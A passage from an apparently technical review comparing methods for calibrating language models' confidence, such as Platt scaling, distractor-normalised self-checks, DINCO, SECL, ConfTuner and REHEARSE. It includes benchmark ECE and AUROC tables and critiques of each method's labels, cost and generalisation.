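| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.244 | 0.481 | 0.56 to 0.61 |
| Normalised self-check, raw | 0.065 | 0.223 | 0.694 | not given |
| Normalised self-check, temperature scaling | 0.029 | 0.218 | 0.692 | 0.14 to 0.86 |

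Platt scaling cut the ECE of stated confidence to 0.021 by giving every answer a score between 0.56 and 0.61. The model answered 57.6% of the questions correctly, and a constant score of 0.576 would have had the same Brier score, 0.244. The rescaled score therefore matches the average accuracy but gives almost no information about which answers are wrong. The small drops in AUROC probably come from pooling five test groups, each with a slightly different fitted function.

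Temperature and Platt scaling need few labeled answers because they fit only one or two numbers. The standard error of the model's measured accuracy is a rough guide to how many are needed. If the model is right 60% of the time, this error is 0.05 with 100 labeled answers, 0.024 with 400 and 0.012 with 1,600. A few hundred should be enough to remove most of a gap of 0.2 or 0.3 between confidence and accuracy, though isotonic regression needs more.

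A fitted function can fail when the questions change. Platt scaling gave Gemma 2 2B an overall ECE of 0.035, with scores between 0.42 and 0.55. But the model answered 18.6% of the GSM8K questions and 73.8% of the ARC questions correctly, so the rescaled scores were at least 0.23 too high on the maths problems and 0.19 too low on the science questions, even though the fitting data included both. For token probabilities, a change in answer length can also make the fitted function inaccurate, as it did in Spiess and colleagues' tests on code.

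### Normalising over distractors

Wang and Stengel-Eskin call a model's bias towards affirming whatever answer it is shown suggestibility. The bias can be measured because such a model will also affirm alternative answers. They had Qwen3-8B check ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and added up the P(True) scores for each question. The totals were higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly, so a high total is a sign that the model's answer may be wrong, which the score for a single answer can't provide.

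The correction uses distractors, which are plausible alternative answers. The model checks its own answer and each distractor in separate prompts, and a formula compares the results. Hedna and colleagues use a softmax:

Normalised P(True) = exp(log P(answer) / τ) / Σ over the answer and distractors of exp(log P(candidate) / τ)

P is the raw self-check score and τ is a temperature. With τ = 1, the formula divides the answer's score by the total. Lowering τ gives the leading candidate a larger share, and raising it makes the candidates' shares more even.

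Wang and Stengel-Eskin also divide by the total, but only when it is above 1:

Normalised P(True) = P(answer) / max(1, total)

Suppose a model answers "Canberra", and the distractors are "Sydney" and "Melbourne".

| Raw P(True) for Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | Softmax, τ = 0.7 | Softmax, τ = 1 | Softmax, τ = 3 | Division by max(1, total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
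| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

The raw self-check score for "Canberra" is 0.9 in the first two rows, but normalising lowers it when the other cities also score high. In the last row, where all three answers have low raw scores, the softmax still gives "Canberra" about the same confidence as in the first row, while the second formula gives it 0.02.

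Hedna and colleagues give the softmax without the logarithm in their main text and with it in their appendix. They probably used the appendix version, because scores from the other version cannot exceed 0.51 with four distractors and τ = 0.7, and the scores for Llama 3.2 3B went well above this.

For Llama 3.2 3B, normalising lowered the self-check's ECE from 0.161 to 0.065 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.694. However, these results are for the best temperature tested, τ = 0.7. At τ = 1.5 the ECE was 0.169, slightly worse than without normalising.

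Sequence probability can benefit from a similar correction when the possible answers are known. Xie and colleagues divided the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all the labels. On four classification tasks, this raised the average AUROC of Gemma 3 4B from 0.51 to 0.74 but made almost no difference for GLM-4 9B.

### DINCO

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's full method, DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), combines the normalised self-check with repeated sampling. It finds five distractors with beam search, which keeps several likely answers at once instead of only the likeliest. A small separate model judges whether pairs of answers imply or contradict each other, and distractors count for less if they repeat one another or don't contradict the original answer. The final score is

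DINCO = ½ × normalised P(True) + ½ × sampled label probability

with five samples for the second part. Wang and Stengel-Eskin combine the two because they carry different information. For Qwen3-8B, the answer with the highest generation probability also had the highest self-check score on only 592 of 1,000 questions.

The table gives AUROC. The first four models answered TriviaQA questions, and the last two answered SimpleQA, a harder set of short factual questions.

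| Model | Raw self-check | Normalised self-check | Sequence probability | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.817 | 0.853 | 0.819 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.720 | 0.806 | 0.774 | 0.835 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.826 | 0.845 | 0.764 | 0.864 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.702 | 0.791 | 0.790 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.644 | 0.729 | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.662 | 0.773 | 0.762 |

Normalising improved the self-check's ranking in all six models, which rescaling could not have done. Among the four small models, the raw self-check was ahead of sequence probability only in Llama, but after normalising it was ahead in three and level in the fourth.

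With GPT-4.1 and Gemini, sequence probability still ranked answers better than the normalised self-check, by 0.07 and 0.11. The SQL results would suggest the opposite for large models, although the harder questions may partly explain this. Adding the samples brought DINCO close to sequence probability but not past it.

Calibration improved more consistently. Averaged over the six models, ECE was 0.345 for the raw self-check, 0.152 after normalising and 0.103 for DINCO. Sequence probability averaged 0.185 without rescaling, and rescaling could easily have improved its calibration.

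Without the step that compares distractors, the normalised self-check's ECE for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.171 to 0.358, worse than the raw self-check's 0.240. Without that comparison, different wordings of the same answer count as competitors, so paraphrases of a correct answer lower its confidence score.

A version for models whose token probabilities are unavailable replaces P(True) with a written probability and asks the model to list distractors. Its AUROC was only 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.697 for Gemini, but its ECE was lower than that of ordinary stated confidence with several guesses. For closed models, the method is therefore more useful for calibration than for finding errors.

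Separate prompts are an important part of the design. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) instead showed nine models the correct answer and three distractors in the same prompt. GPT-4o's ECE on SimpleQA fell from 0.450 to 0.037, but its accuracy rose from 35% to 73% because the prompt turned open questions into multiple-choice ones. This correction isn't usable in practice because it requires knowing the correct answer. On the easier TriviaQA questions, GPT-4o's ECE rose slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083.

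### SECL: training a model on its own self-checks

Running five extra checks on every question is expensive. SECL (Self-Calibrating Language Models), which Hedna and colleagues published in April 2026, uses the normalised self-check on some questions to train the model's stated confidence. It works on a stream of questions, in four steps:

1. The model answers each question and states a confidence from 0 to 9. The method reads the probabilities of all ten digits and takes their average, so the result can fall between two digits.
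2. A detector tracks the entropy of the model's output. If entropy stays above its running average for long enough, the detector concludes that the kind of question has changed and starts training for the next 50 questions.
3. During those 50 questions, the original model, without any of the new training, computes the normalised self-check for each answer.
4. If the two scores differ by more than one of ten confidence bins, a small weight update moves the stated confidence towards the self-check.

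The size of each move is limited:

Target = stated + 0.5 × (self-check − stated, limited to between −0.15 and 0.15)

If the stated confidence is 0.95 and the self-check gives 0.35, the difference of −0.60 becomes −0.15, and the target is 0.875. The updates accumulate over the stream and use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Hedna and colleagues tested SECL on the same 2,000 questions, one dataset after another.

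| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, normalised self-check | ECE, SECL | AUROC, stated | AUROC, normalised self-check | AUROC, SECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.718 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini (3.8B) | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.521 |

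SECL had the lowest ECE for all four models, lower than the self-check it learned from. But its ranking was worse than the self-check's in every model, and worse than the original stated confidence in three. Its Brier scores for Gemma and Phi were 0.254 and 0.251, worse than the 0.250 and 0.223 that would result from always using the model's accuracy as the confidence. Much of the improvement in ECE may therefore come from moving confidence towards the average accuracy.

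The choice of models also favours SECL, since Hedna and colleagues picked only ones whose normalised self-check was already better calibrated than their stated confidence. Qwen2.5 3B's self-check was worse calibrated than its stated confidence even with the best temperature (0.257 against 0.247), so SECL had no better score to train on.

They describe SECL as needing no labels, which is true of the weight updates. But the τ they chose for each model was the one with the lowest reported ECE, and computing ECE requires marked answers. Reversing the order of the questions raised SECL's ECE from 0.083 to 0.189 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.056 to 0.149 for Gemma. With a stream twice as long, Phi's ECE was 0.259, compared with 0.192 for its untrained stated confidence.

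With enough labeled answers, temperature scaling alone could give similar calibration. It brought the ECE of stated confidence to between 0.047 and 0.080 across the four models. SECL makes most sense when labels are few and the questions keep changing.

### Teaching the self-check with marked answers

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues corrected the self-check by training it. They collected about 20,000 answers to questions from 16 datasets, marked each one right or wrong, and used LoRA to train six models with 7 or 13 billion parameters to predict the mark. About 1,000 marked answers were enough to beat the untrained methods. More answers improved the results further, but the gains shrank after about 5,000.

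Training only a small network on top of the frozen model worked less well, especially on open questions. Without a penalty in training for changing the model's ordinary predictions too much, average ECE was 29.9% instead of 10.8%.

The trained self-checks carried over quite well to new subjects and question formats. They did about as well on social science questions as on other subjects, although the training data contained almost no social science. Models trained on open questions also worked on multiple-choice ones, but the reverse was harder. On programming problems, Mistral 7B's AUROC rose from 0.662 to 0.851 and its ECE fell from 0.702 to 0.214. Llama 2 7B's AUROC also rose, but its ECE got worse. It had only two correct solutions, so its results are weak evidence.

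The models learned, in part, which questions are hard. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by replacing the answers in the training data with wrong ones while keeping the original marks. Training on this data still produced surprisingly good scores, but they were much worse than those from training on the real answers, so the models had also learned something about the answers.

Training can improve token probabilities at the same time. Xie and colleagues tested this with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B, starting from the same version they used for their GRPO and DPO experiments.

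| Score | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability, four tasks | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Boolean self-check, three tasks | 0.161 | 0.049 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Both scores improved substantially. But Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same seven tasks, so the results don't show how well the improvement carries over to other tasks.

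They also showed why calibration can matter even for a system that only needs a cut-off. Their system looked up documents whenever confidence fell below the cut-off. With the original model, raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1. After fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so an operator could choose how often the system looked up documents.

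### ConfTuner and scoring rules

Stated confidence needs a different loss, because the model writes a number instead of choosing between "true" and "false". Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted the Brier score to this case:

Loss = Σ over possible numbers of (probability of writing the number) × (number − outcome)²

Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of writing 0.9 as its confidence and a 0.4 probability of writing 0.7. The loss is 0.042 if its answer is right and 0.682 if it is wrong. The expected loss is provably lowest when the model always writes the available number closest to its true chance of being right. Each answer in the training data therefore needs only a right-or-wrong label, not a target confidence.

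They trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions usually combine several facts from Wikipedia. They tested them on HotpotQA and four other datasets covering maths, trivia, reasoning and misconceptions. The last four columns are averages over the four other datasets.

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA, before | After | ECE, other sets, before | After | AUROC, other sets, before | After |
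|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 | 0.568 | 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 | 0.598 | 0.678 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 | 0.522 | 0.654 |

ConfTuner still improved calibration on new questions, but by much less. The results also depended on the training set. When Llama was trained on GSM8K instead, its ECE fell from 0.128 to 0.075 on GSM8K but rose from 0.041 to 0.231 on HotpotQA.

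Over all five sets, Llama's average AUROC was 0.674 with ConfTuner and 0.669 with a Boolean self-check, so training brought stated confidence only to the level of a method that needs no training. ECE was much lower with ConfTuner, at 0.108 against 0.343, but the self-check's scores were raw, and rescaling them could probably remove much of that gap.

A trained model can also score answers from a closed model. Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers. Its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

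Reinforcement learning can use a scoring rule as well. An ordinary reward for right answers ignores the stated confidence. If the reward also subtracts the Brier score, a model whose answer has a 70% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average by stating 0.7 and 0.27 by stating 0.95. Hedna and colleagues describe two such methods from 2025. Stangel and colleagues used a logarithmic rule. Damani and colleagues used the Brier score and cut calibration error by up to 90% on the kinds of questions used in training. They also found that standard reinforcement learning made calibration worse on other kinds of questions.

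A scoring rule can even work through the prompt. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models answer 50 TruthfulQA questions and state a confidence for each. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. At 99%, a correct answer earned 60 and a wrong one lost 187. They then put the record of all 50 rounds before each new question and asked the model to think step by step.

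Across four models and three other question sets, combining the record with step-by-step reasoning lowered average ECE from 0.311 to 0.130. Reasoning alone lowered it to 0.166 and the record alone to 0.279, so most of the improvement came from the reasoning. However, adding the record to the reasoning slightly lowered AUROC, from 0.692 to 0.677.

### Labels, access and computation

| Correction | Marked answers | Access | Computation | On new kinds of questions |
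|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature or Platt scaling | A few hundred | The score only | Almost none | Fails if accuracy or the score's scale changes |
| Softmax over four distractors | Some, to choose τ | Token probabilities | About 6 model passes per question | Adjusts to each question, but τ may not suit them |
| DINCO | None | Token probabilities for the best results | About 10 passes per question | Adjusts to each question |
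| SECL | Some, to choose τ | Weights | 1.8 to 4.6 passes per question on average | Adapts, but depends on the order |
| Trained self-check (Kapoor and colleagues) | 1,000 or more | Weights | 1 to 3 GPU-days of training, then one check per answer | Good across subjects and formats |
| ConfTuner | 2,000 | Weights | 4 minutes of training on four GPUs, then no extra call | Partly carries over |
| REHEARSE | 50 | Prompt only | A longer prompt and written reasoning | Improved average calibration on three other sets |

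DINCO's place in the table depends on the model. In Hedna and colleagues' test, it ranked answers better than SECL did for all four models, but with Gemma 2 2B its ECE was 0.408, worse than plain stated confidence. Its beam search also chose worse answers. Llama 3.2 3B answered 46.6% of the questions correctly with DINCO and 57.6% with ordinary decoding, so it may be better to keep the model's usual answer and use DINCO only to score it.
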